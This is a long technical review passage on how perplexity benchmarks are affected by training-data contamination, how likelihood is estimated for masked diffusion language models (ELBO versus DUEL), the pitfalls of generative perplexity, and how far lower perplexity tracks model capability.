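Word matching is weakest when two texts share content but not wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, collected pairs of training and test items that pose the same programming problem. GPT-3's 13-word rule caught 6.09 per cent of these pairs for one coding benchmark and 0.10 per cent for another. Training on such items can raise coding scores substantially. The effect on perplexity should be smaller, because perplexity depends on how well a model predicts the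 exact words of the test text.

### GPT-2: measuring the overlap

Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia pages from WebText because many tests draw on them. They then measured how much each test set still overlapped with WebText, and compared this with the overlap between the test set and the same benchmark's training set.

| Corpus | 8-word runs also in WebText | 8-word runs also in the corpus's own training portion |
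|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% |
| One Billion Word | 3.75% | 13.19% |
| LAMBADA | 1.2% | – |

The test sets of Penn Treebank, WikiText-103 and One Billion Word overlap more with their own training sets than with GPT-2's training data, so a model trained on one of these corpora could benefit more from overlap than GPT-2 could. One article in the WikiText-103 test set also appears in its training set.

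The measure is also flawed, because it gives WikiText-2 a lower overlap with WebText than WikiText-103, even though the two share the same test articles. WikiText-2 probably scores lower because it has more unknown-word markers, which break up runs of matching words.

Radford and colleagues measured how overlap with the training data affected GPT-2's score on LAMBADA. When they left out every passage with any overlap, the largest model's last-word perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7 and its accuracy fell from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Only about 1 passage in 200 had significant overlap. They concluded that overlap gave a small but consistent benefit across the tests.

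For the other corpora, the percentages give a rough worst case. Sahoo and colleagues' autoregressive baseline has a perplexity of 51.25 on One Billion Word. If it had memorised 3.75 per cent of the tokens and predicted them perfectly, its perplexity on the rest would be about 60. The real effect must be much smaller, because many matches are common phrases that any model predicts well, and no model memorises all the others.

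### GPT-3: leaving corpora out

Before training GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove test text from the training data. Its filter cut out each matching 13-word run along with about 200 characters around it, and deleted any document that these cuts split into more than ten pieces. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time OpenAI found it, retraining was too expensive.

Brown and colleagues did not test GPT-3 on the four Wikipedia-based language-modelling benchmarks used for GPT-2, including both editions of WikiText, because the training data contained almost all of their text. Training went through English Wikipedia 3.4 times on average. They also left out One Billion Word because a large fraction of it was in the training data.

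That left Penn Treebank, on which GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.50, compared with 35.76 for the largest GPT-2. Brown and colleagues considered it safe because its text predates the modern internet. That is plausible, but they published no overlap figure for it, and the file's formatting would make any such figure understate the overlap.

Brown and colleagues kept LAMBADA in their evaluation of GPT-3, although they found that 2,209 of its 5,153 test passages, or 43 per cent, overlapped with the training data. The other 57 per cent were clean. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* mistakenly states that 57 per cent appeared in the training data. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on the overlapping and clean passages, with and without the fill-in-the-blank prompt.

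| LAMBADA passages | Number | Accuracy with blanks (%) | Accuracy without blanks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,153 | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| Overlapping | 2,209 | 86.9 | 78.5 |
| Clean | 2,944 | 86.0 | 77.2 |

By this estimate, contamination raised GPT-3's best score by 0.4 points. The differences of 0.9 and 1.3 points between overlapping and clean passages are small enough to be due to chance. Brown and colleagues caution that the clean passages might be easier, which would hide some of the effect of memorisation. They think this unlikely, partly because small models, which memorise less, showed similar shifts.

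This evidence concerns accuracy on the last word. Contamination could have had a larger effect on whole-passage perplexity, which diffusion papers report. Readers could guess the last words from context, so memorizing the passage adds little there. It could help more with the other 74 tokens, many of which no reader could guess.

### Gopher: removing test text from the training data

DeepMind took a third approach with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the team removed training documents that closely resembled documents in several test sets, including WikiText-103 and LAMBADA. It measured resemblance by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct word sequences two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. The team separately removed the Wikipedia pages used in WikiText-103's validation and test sets, because the filter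 could miss pages that had since been edited.

Gopher reached a perplexity of 8.12 on WikiText-103, less than half of the largest GPT-2's 17.48. A model can therefore score very well without training on the test articles, although Gopher may have trained on other pages about the same subjects.

The filter is less convincing for LAMBADA. A 75-word passage has 63 runs of 13 words, while the source novels average about 87,000 words. Even if a training document contained the whole novel, its Jaccard similarity to the passage would be below 0.1 per cent, so the filter would miss the passage unless it first cut the novel into short pieces.

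*Scaling Language Models* also criticises OpenAI for withholding most perplexity results. OpenAI still reported results for question answering and translation, where a paraphrase in the training data could help the model and go undetected by an n-gram search. Overlap may be easier to detect in language modelling than in those tasks.

DeepMind filtered other test sets out of Gopher's training data, but not the Pile's, which appeared after it had assembled the data. Gopher's largest relative gains on the Pile include those on the arXiv and PubMed portions, and overlap between the training data and the test sets could explain part of them.

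### What "zero-shot" means for newer models

The GPT-2 analysis is the closest evidence for models trained on OpenWebText, but OpenWebText is a separate collection and may contain different pages. The analysis doesn't cover AG News, PubMed or arXiv. Full arXiv papers are probably rare in OpenWebText, because they were mostly PDF files and OpenAI's method extracted text from ordinary web pages. PubMed papers are more likely to appear, because many biomedical papers are available as web pages.

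When researchers train all the models in a comparison on OpenWebText, every model sees the same overlapping passages. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't cancel the effect, since a larger model or one trained for longer may memorise more. Researchers could check this easily because OpenWebText is public and small by current standards. They would only need to find the overlapping passages once and publish the list, and everyone could then report a second score without them.

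For recent models trained on much of the public web, "zero-shot" means only that nobody deliberately tuned the model on the benchmark corpus. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues. Its WikiText perplexity is 7.94, compared with 14.50 for LLaDA. The difference may partly reflect how often each model saw the test articles during training.

*Infini-gram mini* checked 24 benchmarks for contamination, and *FLUX* (2026) removed text matching nine benchmarks from its training data, but neither list includes any of the seven perplexity corpora. The closest result in *Infini-gram mini* is for SQuAD, whose passages, like WikiText's, come from Wikipedia. The paper flagged 40.1 per cent of the SQuAD passages in DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web collection. A model trained on that collection has probably seen much of WikiText too.

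LAMBADA gets more attention. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used GPT-3's procedure to remove LAMBADA passages from web training data. The procedure cuts out the passage but can leave the rest of the novel, including the characters' names, in the training data.

The models in *Gaperon* (2025) lagged behind others on LAMBADA early in training. The paper suggests that the others benefited from book data, which Gaperon left out for copyright reasons. It doesn't measure this effect, and the "Books" dataset it links to contains public-domain books, while LAMBADA comes from unpublished novels.

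Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) compiled 566 reports of contamination or its absence in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*. Their register lists LAMBADA for GPT-3 and AG News for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They count any overlap above zero as contamination and warn that the evidence for different entries is hardly comparable.

If the training data is secret, it is hard to tell from a model's probabilities whether it was trained on a particular text. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites an evaluation in which this kind of inference did barely better than chance on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. One reason is that these models went through the data only about once. The result also suggests that a single exposure usually changes the loss on a text by less than the loss naturally varies between texts. A small reduction on every text could still noticeably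 change a corpus-wide score.

### Testing on text written after training

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use text that didn't exist when the model was trained. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a translation study, used a clean test set from 2024 alongside a contaminated one from 2023. Wei and colleagues drew some of their planted passages from Wikipedia articles about events after their training data ended. Researchers could measure perplexity on similar articles without planting them. For a model trained on OpenWebText, which dates from 2019, any article about events in the 2020s would work.

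New text is also harder, regardless of contamination, because it contains names and events the model has never encountered. A second model known not to have been trained on the old test text can help separate the two effects. Suppose the suspect model has a loss of 2.2 nats per token on old articles and 2.9 on new ones, while the clean model has losses of 3.3 and 3.5. The suspect model's loss rises by 0.7 and the clean model's by 0.2. The difference of 0.5 nats per token is an estimate of the benefit from contamination, provided that the new text would otherwise raise both models' losses equally.

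Developers who control the training data can measure the benefit of contamination more directly. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting known test items, measuring how much they improve the score, and using the result to correct for accidental contamination. Its simulations use Wei and colleagues' models and test sets of 500 questions, 30 per cent of them contaminated. The same method should work for perplexity, with planted passages in place of questions.

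A new test set doesn't stay new for long. *Infini-gram mini* found none of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in the Pile or DCLM-baseline, but found 3 of them in a web crawl from January 2025. A perplexity test built from recent articles would need to be replaced regularly, and scores from different editions wouldn't be comparable unless researchers rescored the older models.

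## Comparing autoregressive and diffusion models on these corpora

The perplexity gap between an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model depends partly on how researchers estimate the diffusion model's likelihood, even when both models use the same training text and tokeniser.

### Why diffusion scores carry a "≤" sign

A masked diffusion model can fill in the same text in many orders, and its predictions depend on the order. Suppose only the two names in "The capital of France is Paris" are still hidden, with these invented probabilities:

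- If the model fills in the country first, it gives "France" 0.05 and then, with "France" visible, gives "Paris" 0.90. The product is 0.045.
- If it fills in the city first, it gives "Paris" 0.02 and then "France" 0.95. The product is 0.019.

A perfectly consistent model would reach the same product both ways, but trained networks only come close. If the model chooses the order at random, its probability for the two names is the average, 0.032. For a text of L tokens, that average runs over L! orders:

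$$p(x) = \frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma}\,\prod_{t=1}^{L} p\big(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}\big)$$

Here σ is an order for filling the positions, and σ(t) is the position filled at step t. For a window of 1,024 tokens, the number of possible orders has 2,640 digits. Sampling a few orders doesn't help much, because a small number of unusually favourable ones can dominate the average.

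Researchers therefore average the logarithms of the products, which random sampling can estimate. This average is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma}\,\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p\big(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}\big)$$

In the example, averaging the logarithms of 0.045 and 0.019 gives the logarithm of 0.029, which is below the true probability of 0.032. This underestimate raises the perplexity over the two tokens from 5.59 to 5.85, so the result appears as "≤ 5.85". The bound equals the true perplexity only if the model gives the text the same probability in every order.

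In practice, instead of drawing a whole order, the scorer picks a share t between 0 and 1, blanks out that share of the window at random, sums the loss on the blanked tokens and divides by t. The average of this result over all shares and all choices of blanks equals the ELBO. Sahoo and colleagues take one such draw per window and spread the values of t evenly to reduce the noise.

Single draws are still very noisy. In *Esoteric Language Models*, Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the estimate 100 times on one OpenWebText passage and found a standard deviation of 0.56 nats per token, even with ten draws per estimate. Most of this noise averages out over a large corpus, and MDLM's perplexity on the One Billion Word test set varied by only 0.01 between repeated evaluations. The Penn Treebank validation set fills fewer than a hundred windows, so its score is probably less stable.

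### MDLM's seven scores

The table gives Sahoo and colleagues' full results. The last column shows how far MDLM's bound lies above or below the autoregressive score, and the last row gives the scores on held-out text from OpenWebText, the training corpus.

| Corpus | Autoregressive | SEDD | MDLM | MDLM against autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 82.05 | ≤ 100.09 | ≤ 95.26 | +16% |
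| WikiText | 25.75 | ≤ 34.28 | ≤ 32.83 | +27% |
| One Billion Word | 51.25 | ≤ 68.20 | ≤ 67.01 | +31% |
| AG News | 52.09 | ≤ 62.09 | ≤ 61.15 | +17% |
| LAMBADA | 51.28 | ≤ 49.86 | ≤ 47.52 | −7% |
| PubMed | 49.01 | ≤ 44.53 | ≤ 41.89 | −15% |
| arXiv | 41.73 | ≤ 38.48 | ≤ 37.37 | −10% |
| OpenWebText | 17.54 | ≤ 24.10 | ≤ 23.21 | +32% |

MDLM's reported perplexities are upper bounds, so its true perplexities can only be lower, and the bound can't explain its three leads. Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain them. When Turok and colleagues rescored the released MDLM model, its seven bounds moved by up to 5 per cent, but it still led by 7 per cent on LAMBADA and arXiv and by 10 per cent on PubMed.

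The amount of training is harder to compare. A diffusion model learns only from the tokens that are masked at each step, which is half of them on average. Sahoo and colleagues therefore describe training the autoregressive baseline for half as many steps, so that both models learn from the same number of tokens. Turok and colleagues list a million steps for both the baseline and the diffusion models.

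Half as much training would put the baseline at a disadvantage, but probably a small one. Sahoo, Yang and colleagues list an autoregressive perplexity of 17.90 on OpenWebText after 250,000 steps, 2 per cent above the 17.54 of the longer-trained baseline. That difference is too small to explain leads of 7 to 15 per cent, unless extra training helps far more on unfamiliar text.

Diffusion models gain more than autoregressive models from long training. MDLM's perplexity bound on OpenWebText is 25.19 after 250,000 steps and 23.21 after a million. Sahoo and colleagues also trained and tested both designs on One Billion Word. MDLM's bound was 21 per cent above the autoregressive model's perplexity, but only 10 per cent above it when both were trained ten times as long. The percentage by which diffusion trails therefore depends on the length of training.

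### DUEL: following one order

Random orders are convenient for training, but large diffusion models don't generate text that way. They typically fill in the position where they are most confident, then look again and choose the next. Turok and colleagues point out that such a rule leaves only one possible order for any given text, so the sum over orders shrinks to a single term. Their method, DUEL, computes it as follows:

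1. Hide every token of the text.
2. Run the model once to get its predictions for all the hidden positions.
3. Apply the generation rule to those predictions to choose the next position.
4. Look up the log-probability of the token that really stands there, and add it to the total.
5. Reveal that token and return to step 2 until nothing is hidden.

The rule may use only the visible tokens and the model's predictions. In the example about France, the model's top prediction might be "China" for the country, at 0.08, and "Beijing" for the city, at 0.06. The rule picks the country first because 0.08 is higher, whether or not "China" is right. DUEL then records the 0.05 for "France" and the 0.90 for "Paris". Under this rule the probability of the two names is exactly 0.045, and the perplexity is 4.71. If the rule instead chose the position whose hidden token had the highest probability, it would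 be using the answers, and the score would no longer be a likelihood.

Turok and colleagues tested models that fill in one token at a time, applying the confidence rule within blocks of four tokens. Their table includes BD3-LM, which was designed to process blocks from left to right. Each pair below gives the ELBO perplexity and then the DUEL perplexity.

| Corpus | Autoregressive | SEDD | MDLM | BD3-LM |
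|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 81.07 | 96.33, 91.56 | 90.96, 87.57 | 96.81, 83.94 |
| WikiText | 25.32 | 35.98, 31.63 | 33.22, 30.97 | 31.31, 29.43 |
| One Billion Word | 51.14 | 68.14, 64.39 | 64.94, 60.94 | 60.88, 57.98 |
| AG News | 52.11 | 67.82, 63.78 | 62.78, 59.81 | 61.67, 56.73 |
| LAMBADA | 52.13 | 48.93, 46.01 | 48.29, 48.42 | 50.03, 48.56 |
| PubMed | 48.59 | 45.93, 39.31 | 43.64, 41.96 | 42.52, 41.41 |
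| arXiv | 41.22 | 40.52, 35.48 | 38.35, 37.57 | 39.20, 38.11 |

On the four corpora where the autoregressive model leads, DUEL removes between 22 and 82 per cent of the gap, measured in perplexity points. The 82 per cent, from BD3-LM on Penn Treebank, is an outlier; the next highest figure is 52 per cent, and SEDD and MDLM both average 30 per cent. The autoregressive model still leads all three diffusion models on all four corpora.

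DUEL can also change which diffusion model looks best. MDLM beats SEDD on all seven corpora under the ELBO, but SEDD is ahead on LAMBADA, PubMed and arXiv under DUEL. SEDD's DUEL perplexity on PubMed is 19 per cent below the autoregressive model's.

MDLM's LAMBADA score is slightly worse under DUEL than under the ELBO, which would be impossible if DUEL computed the exact value of the likelihood that the ELBO bounds. The same trained network defines a different probability distribution for each way of choosing which positions to fill in next. The ELBO bounds the likelihood for random orders, while DUEL gives the likelihood for one particular rule. A group could get a flattering score by trying several rules and reporting the best, so papers should state the rule alongside the score.

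The likelihood for random orders may itself be much better than the ELBO suggests. Sahoo, Yang and colleagues estimated it by drawing K orders and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(x \mid \sigma_k)\right]$$

With K equal to 1 this is the ELBO, and it approaches the true value as K grows. For an MDLM trained on One Billion Word, using 1,000 orders lowered the perplexity from 31.78 to 26.82, which closes 55 per cent of the gap to an autoregressive model's 22.83. Turok and colleagues start from the same bound of 31.78 and reach only 29.03 with DUEL, so on this corpus random orders give held-out text a higher likelihood than the confidence rule does.

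The improvement is 22 nats per 128-token window, so a typical window must have been over a billion times as probable under the best of the 1,000 orders as under the average order. The calculation takes too much compute to run for MDLM on 1,024-token windows, the length used for the seven corpora.

Sahoo, Yang and colleagues did carry it out at that length, with 1,000 orders, for their own diffusion design, which needs less compute. The perplexity on OpenWebText fell only from 30.06 to 29.31. They suggest that longer contexts make the bound tighter, but 1,000 orders may also be too few. The fall is 26 nats per window, more than the 17 nats the same design gained on One Billion Word with 5,000 orders, but each window has eight times as many tokens. It is therefore still unknown how loose the seven published bounds are.

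DUEL is also slow because it runs the model once for every token. When Turok and colleagues used it on MDLM, it took about 11 seconds per window, over 1,300 times as long as a single ELBO draw.

All these scores also describe slow generation, one token at a time, so they don't show how much perplexity rises when a model fills several positions at once. If MDLM fills each block of four tokens in one step, its DUEL perplexity on a sample of OpenWebText rises from 22.78 to 116.64, because it chooses the four tokens independently.

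### Training cost and multiple-choice answers

A small change in loss can make a large difference to estimates of training compute. An earlier study had concluded that masked diffusion models need about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues used DUEL with a strict left-to-right order to rescore that study's models, which have 19 million to about 1 billion parameters, on up to 800 held-out passages.

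At the largest training budget, the autoregressive loss was 2.436 nats per token. The diffusion loss was 2.897 by the ELBO and 2.825 by DUEL, a difference of about 7 per cent in perplexity. If loss falls with computation C as C to the power −a, the extra computation a diffusion model needs is

$$\text{ratio} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{diffusion}}}{L_{\text{autoregressive}}}\right)^{1/a}$$

The fitted value of a is 0.0626 for the ELBO, which gives a ratio of 15.9, and 0.0661 for DUEL, which gives 9.4. Because the calculation raises the loss ratio to a power of about 15 or 16, a small improvement in loss greatly reduces the result, which is also sensitive to errors in the fitted curve. Both ratios are extrapolations, since the diffusion models would need roughly ten times the largest budget tested to match the autoregressive loss at that budget.

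The method of estimating likelihood also affects benchmark scores, because evaluators often take the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Turok and colleagues scored LLaDA on six tests without changing the model.

| Test | ELBO (%) | DUEL, confidence rule (%) | DUEL, left to right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuTual (dialogue) | 50.1 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
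| LogiQA (logic) | 34.1 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 55.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 41.0 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |

The average rises from 54.3 per cent to 56.8 with the confidence rule and 58.5 with left-to-right order. Some of the gain probably comes from removing sampling noise. The ELBO scores use 128 random draws per answer, and accuracy on LSAT reading comprehension was still rising with the number of draws, from 43.9 per cent with 32 to 52.0 with 64 and 55.4 with 128. More draws might therefore close part of the gap. DUEL needed only 18 to 29 runs of the model per answer, so it takes less compute for short texts.

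### Are diffusion models more robust on unfamiliar text?

Sahoo and colleagues tentatively attribute MDLM's three leads to its training in filling blanks, which might make it more robust on text unlike OpenWebText. The main difficulty for this explanation is Penn Treebank, where MDLM trails by 16 per cent even though the corpus has the highest perplexity of the seven for every model in their table and its processed format looks very little like a web page.

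The autoregressive model's perplexity on a corpus doesn't predict whether it will beat the diffusion model, MDLM. The autoregressive model scores between 51 and 53 on LAMBADA, One Billion Word and AG News, but MDLM's perplexity is 7 per cent lower on LAMBADA, 31 per cent higher on One Billion Word and 17 per cent higher on AG News.

The results better fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, that MDLM's loss generally rises less than the autoregressive model's on text unlike the training data, even where MDLM remains behind. If unfamiliar text added the same loss to both models, MDLM's perplexity would stay 32 per cent higher, as it is on OpenWebText. Instead, the gap is half that on Penn Treebank and AG News and slightly below 32 per cent on WikiText and One Billion Word, while MDLM has the lower perplexity on the other three corpora. Turok and colleagues' rescoring shows a similar pattern,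 except that the gap on WikiText is as large as on OpenWebText.

MDLM's advantage is unlikely to come from seeing text on both sides of a gap, as diffusion models often do. In DUEL's test with blocks of four tokens filled from left to right, the model has at most three later tokens to help with any prediction, and usually fewer. MDLM still leads by 7 per cent on LAMBADA, 14 on PubMed and 9 on arXiv. Its advantage must come mainly from what it learned in training, or from a weakness in the baseline.

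BD3-LM is close to an ablation of the training method, because it learns to fill in blanks only within a short block, with all the earlier text visible. It leads on the same three corpora, but Sahoo, Yang and colleagues note that the public BD3-LM models are fine-tuned versions of MDLM, so they could have inherited the advantage. Training a BD3-LM from scratch on OpenWebText and scoring it on these corpora would be a cleaner test of whether the advantage depends on practice with blanks scattered over a whole window.

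Repetition in training could also matter. A million training steps cover OpenWebText nearly 60 times. An autoregressive model is trained on the same predictions in every pass, while a diffusion model has different blanks to fill each time. The autoregressive model might therefore overfit to web text. Researchers could test this by scoring checkpoints from throughout the baseline's training. If PubMed perplexity rose late in training while OpenWebText perplexity kept falling, repetition would be a likely cause.

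The retrained baseline may be weak on LAMBADA. GPT-2 small, an autoregressive model of similar size, has a perplexity of 44.66 in Deschenaux and Gulcehre's recalculation, better than both MDLM and the retrained baseline. The comparison is rough, because GPT-2 had different training data and the scores may come from different portions of the corpus, and on WikiText the retrained baseline is far ahead of GPT-2. Still, an autoregressive model can evidently predict the LAMBADA passages about as well as MDLM does.

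Leading on three of the seven datasets is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. PubMed and arXiv rank models almost identically, so they count as little more than one result, and the zero-shot table includes only one model of each design. A proper test would score several training runs on texts chosen in advance to be progressively less like OpenWebText.

### One model name, several scores

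A score labelled "MDLM" can refer to different models. On WikiText, Sahoo and colleagues report a perplexity of 32.83, and Turok and colleagues get 33.22 from the released model. Hu and colleagues, in their paper on representation-based diffusion, report 46.78. Another published figure, 37.08, probably comes from a version trained for 250,000 steps, like the one in Sahoo, Yang and colleagues' comparison. This is plausible because 37.08 is 13 per cent above the original score, and the shorter-trained version is 9 per cent worse on OpenWebText.

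| | Original MDLM | Hu and colleagues' MDLM |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Windows per step | 512 | 512 |
| Tokens per window | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Tokeniser | GPT-2 | Qwen2 |
| WikiText | ≤ 32.83 | ≤ 46.78 |
| LAMBADA | ≤ 47.52 | ≤ 116.30 |
| PubMed | ≤ 41.89 | ≤ 71.65 |

Hu and colleagues retrained MDLM for a twentieth of the original steps, which must account for much of the difference. The Qwen2 tokeniser's vocabulary is also about three times as large as GPT-2's, which probably raises the perplexity per token further.

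Retraining the MDLM baseline this way makes for a reasonable comparison with the new model, RMDM, which used the same tokeniser and number of training steps. But the autoregressive column repeats Sahoo and colleagues' scores on every corpus, and those come from a model that used the GPT-2 tokeniser and trained for at least ten times as many steps. A reader of that table would conclude that MDLM is far behind the autoregressive model on LAMBADA and PubMed, but the original MDLM is ahead on both.

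RMDM's own scores have a more basic problem. The model receives a numerical summary of the whole text, which a separate pretrained network computes, and uses it to coordinate its predictions. When RMDM generates text, the summary is random. But the formula from which Hu and colleagues derive their test perplexity uses a summary of the very text that the model has to predict. A valid bound has to charge for that information:

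$$-\log p(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[-\log p(x \mid z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here z is the summary, q(z | x) is its distribution given the text, and p(z) is the distribution RMDM samples from during generation. The last term is a penalty for the information in the summary, and the paper's formula leaves it out. For models trained on OpenWebText, the summary contains 16 numbers per token, so the missing penalty could be large.

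This could help explain why RMDM reaches 17.00 on One Billion Word when trained on that corpus, better than the autoregressive models in the same table. Hu and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage comes from padding tokens, which the summary helps the model predict. If the zero-shot scores use the same formula, they aren't upper bounds on perplexity either, and RMDM's lower zero-shot score on One Billion Word (48.57 against the autoregressive model's 51.25) doesn't show that it predicts the text better.

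### Generative perplexity scores a model's own text

Papers on diffusion models often also report generative perplexity, which does not use these corpora. The model being tested generates texts, and another model, usually GPT-2 Large, computes their perplexity. In one test by Sahoo, Yang and colleagues, MDLM's generative perplexity was 41.92, which is not directly related to its perplexity of 32.83 on WikiText.

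The two measures reward different things. If p is the distribution of the tested model's output and r is the scoring model, then per token

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{gen}} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$$

The entropy term in ordinary perplexity comes from the human text, so it is the same for every model. In generative perplexity it comes from the tested model's own output, so a model can lower it by writing repetitive text. A program that printed one word a thousand times would get a generative perplexity close to 1.

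Simple generation rules can lower generative perplexity by producing repetitive text, even if their designers didn't intend this. Turok and colleagues had a small BD3-LM write texts while filling in eight tokens per step. With a plain left-to-right rule, one sample ended in the letter "I" repeated 264 times and had a generative perplexity of 4.76. A rule that fills in positions where the model's first choice is well ahead of its second produced a garbled but recognisable news story about Warsaw, which scored 336.1. Under DUEL, the ranking reversed, with the left-to-right rule scoring 240.3 and the other rule 141.3.

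To test such rankings more widely, they had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare about 500 pairs of samples for each of 24 pairings of rules. It was shown each pair in both orders and wasn't told which rule had produced which text. It clearly preferred one rule in 14 pairings, and DUEL's ranking matched that preference in all 14, while generative perplexity's matched in 8. For the small model, generative perplexity matched in only 1 of 7 pairings. For LLaDA, whose samples didn't collapse into repetition in the same way, it matched in all 7.

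Generative perplexity can still mislead on individual samples, even without repetition. One LLaDA text about volcanoes began in fluent prose and ended in gibberish, while another rambled but made sense throughout. The judge preferred the rambling text, but its generative perplexity was 34.1, compared with 9.8 for the other, because the fluent opening outweighed the gibberish in the average.

Differences in generative perplexity can also exaggerate differences in quality. With 1,024 generation steps, Hu and colleagues report 34.58 for RMDM, 30 per cent lower than the 49.68 for their retrained MDLM. Their language-model judge scored the two almost equally, at 2.41 and 2.36, with error margins of about 0.08. At 32 steps the judge's scores differed clearly, at 2.12 and 1.95. RMDM's summary is random when generative perplexity is measured, so the uncounted information doesn't affect the result.

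How samples are selected also matters. Sahoo, Yang and colleagues found that BD3-LM's public code tests each sample for quality and, if the sample fails, generates a replacement, trying up to ten times. They turned this off for their comparison. They also report the samples' entropy alongside generative perplexity, which reveals the most obvious repetition.

Ordinary perplexity doesn't measure how well a model writes under a time limit. Sahoo, Yang and colleagues' diffusion model has a worse perplexity than MDLM on OpenWebText (30.06 against 25.19), but it can reuse earlier computation and so take more steps in the same time. They report that it writes better samples than MDLM at every time budget they tested.

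## Whether a lower perplexity means a more capable model

Papers that report the seven zero-shot perplexities often say little about what the models can do, so readers have to judge how strongly a lower perplexity suggests a more capable model. This depends mainly on how else the models differ.

### Models of one family

When models share a design and training data, perplexity and task results usually improve together. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters, using the same architecture and corpus. Some models went through the text several times, and others also trained on paraphrases of it. Across model sizes and training recipes, average accuracy on five tasks, including LAMBADA, followed a single curve when plotted against bits per byte on held-out documents, so bits per byte was enough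 to predict accuracy.

The largest of these models has over 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline model with seven that used different forms of data augmentation, all with 150 million parameters. All seven had a higher average accuracy across five tasks than the baseline, which scored 41.0 per cent, but the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. A difference of 0.05 nats in loss corresponded to only one or two points of accuracy, and scores on individual tasks were very noisy. That difference in loss is equivalent to a 5 per cent difference in perplexity, slightly more than MDLM's lead over SEDD on OpenWebText.

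In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the within-family view "perplexity-capability correspondence": models trained on the same data that have the same perplexity also have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, tokeniser or settings such as the learning rate. They assume it holds and credit it to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (*LLMs on the Line*).

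The list of permitted differences doesn't include the training objective, which is the prediction task a model learns from. Autoregressive and masked diffusion models have different objectives, so the correspondence may not hold between them, and the seven-corpus comparisons may not be a good guide to their capability even though most of the models train on OpenWebText. Several of the clearest counterexamples below involve a change of objective.

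The correspondence also does not imply that task results improve steadily as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Loss may still have mattered in the other 61 per cent, because accuracy can stay at chance level for a long time and then rise suddenly. Two models with equal loss could be equally good at such a task even if nobody could have predicted their accuracy from the loss alone.

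### Compression and benchmark scores across families

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether the link between perplexity and capability holds across 31 public models from many organisations, with different tokenisers, training data and, in a few cases, architectures. The title refers to compression because a language model can be used to compress text, and the more probability it gives to a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it.

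Huang and colleagues measured bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte for English, on three collections of about 100 million characters or more: web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers from arXiv. All the text dated from mid to late 2023, so the models were less likely to have trained on it. Every model had the same context window of 1,900 tokens, and a sliding window gave most predictions a long context. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfectly straight line as bits per character fall.

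| Benchmark | Text used to measure compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | All three collections | −0.93 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Web pages | −0.951 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Web pages | −0.890 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | Web pages | −0.881 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | GitHub code | −0.946 |

This is strong evidence that perplexity on fresh, well-chosen text tracks ability across a wide range of models, but less direct evidence that the seven-corpus scores do.

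The text used to measure perplexity has to match the task. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. Nobody has established which tasks, if any, the processed Penn Treebank matches. Even the arXiv corpus isn't a close substitute for the mathematics papers Huang and colleagues used, because it mixes many subjects and replaces formulas with placeholders.

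The correlation also grew stronger with more text, levelling off at around 3 million characters. Penn Treebank's validation portion has perhaps 400,000 characters and WikiText's a little over a million.

The models were also much larger than those in most diffusion papers, nearly all with at least 6 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to models that haven't acquired the abilities in question. Benchmark scores differed from the fitted line by about 3 points on average, so the line can separate a weak model from a strong one but can't reliably rank two similar ones.

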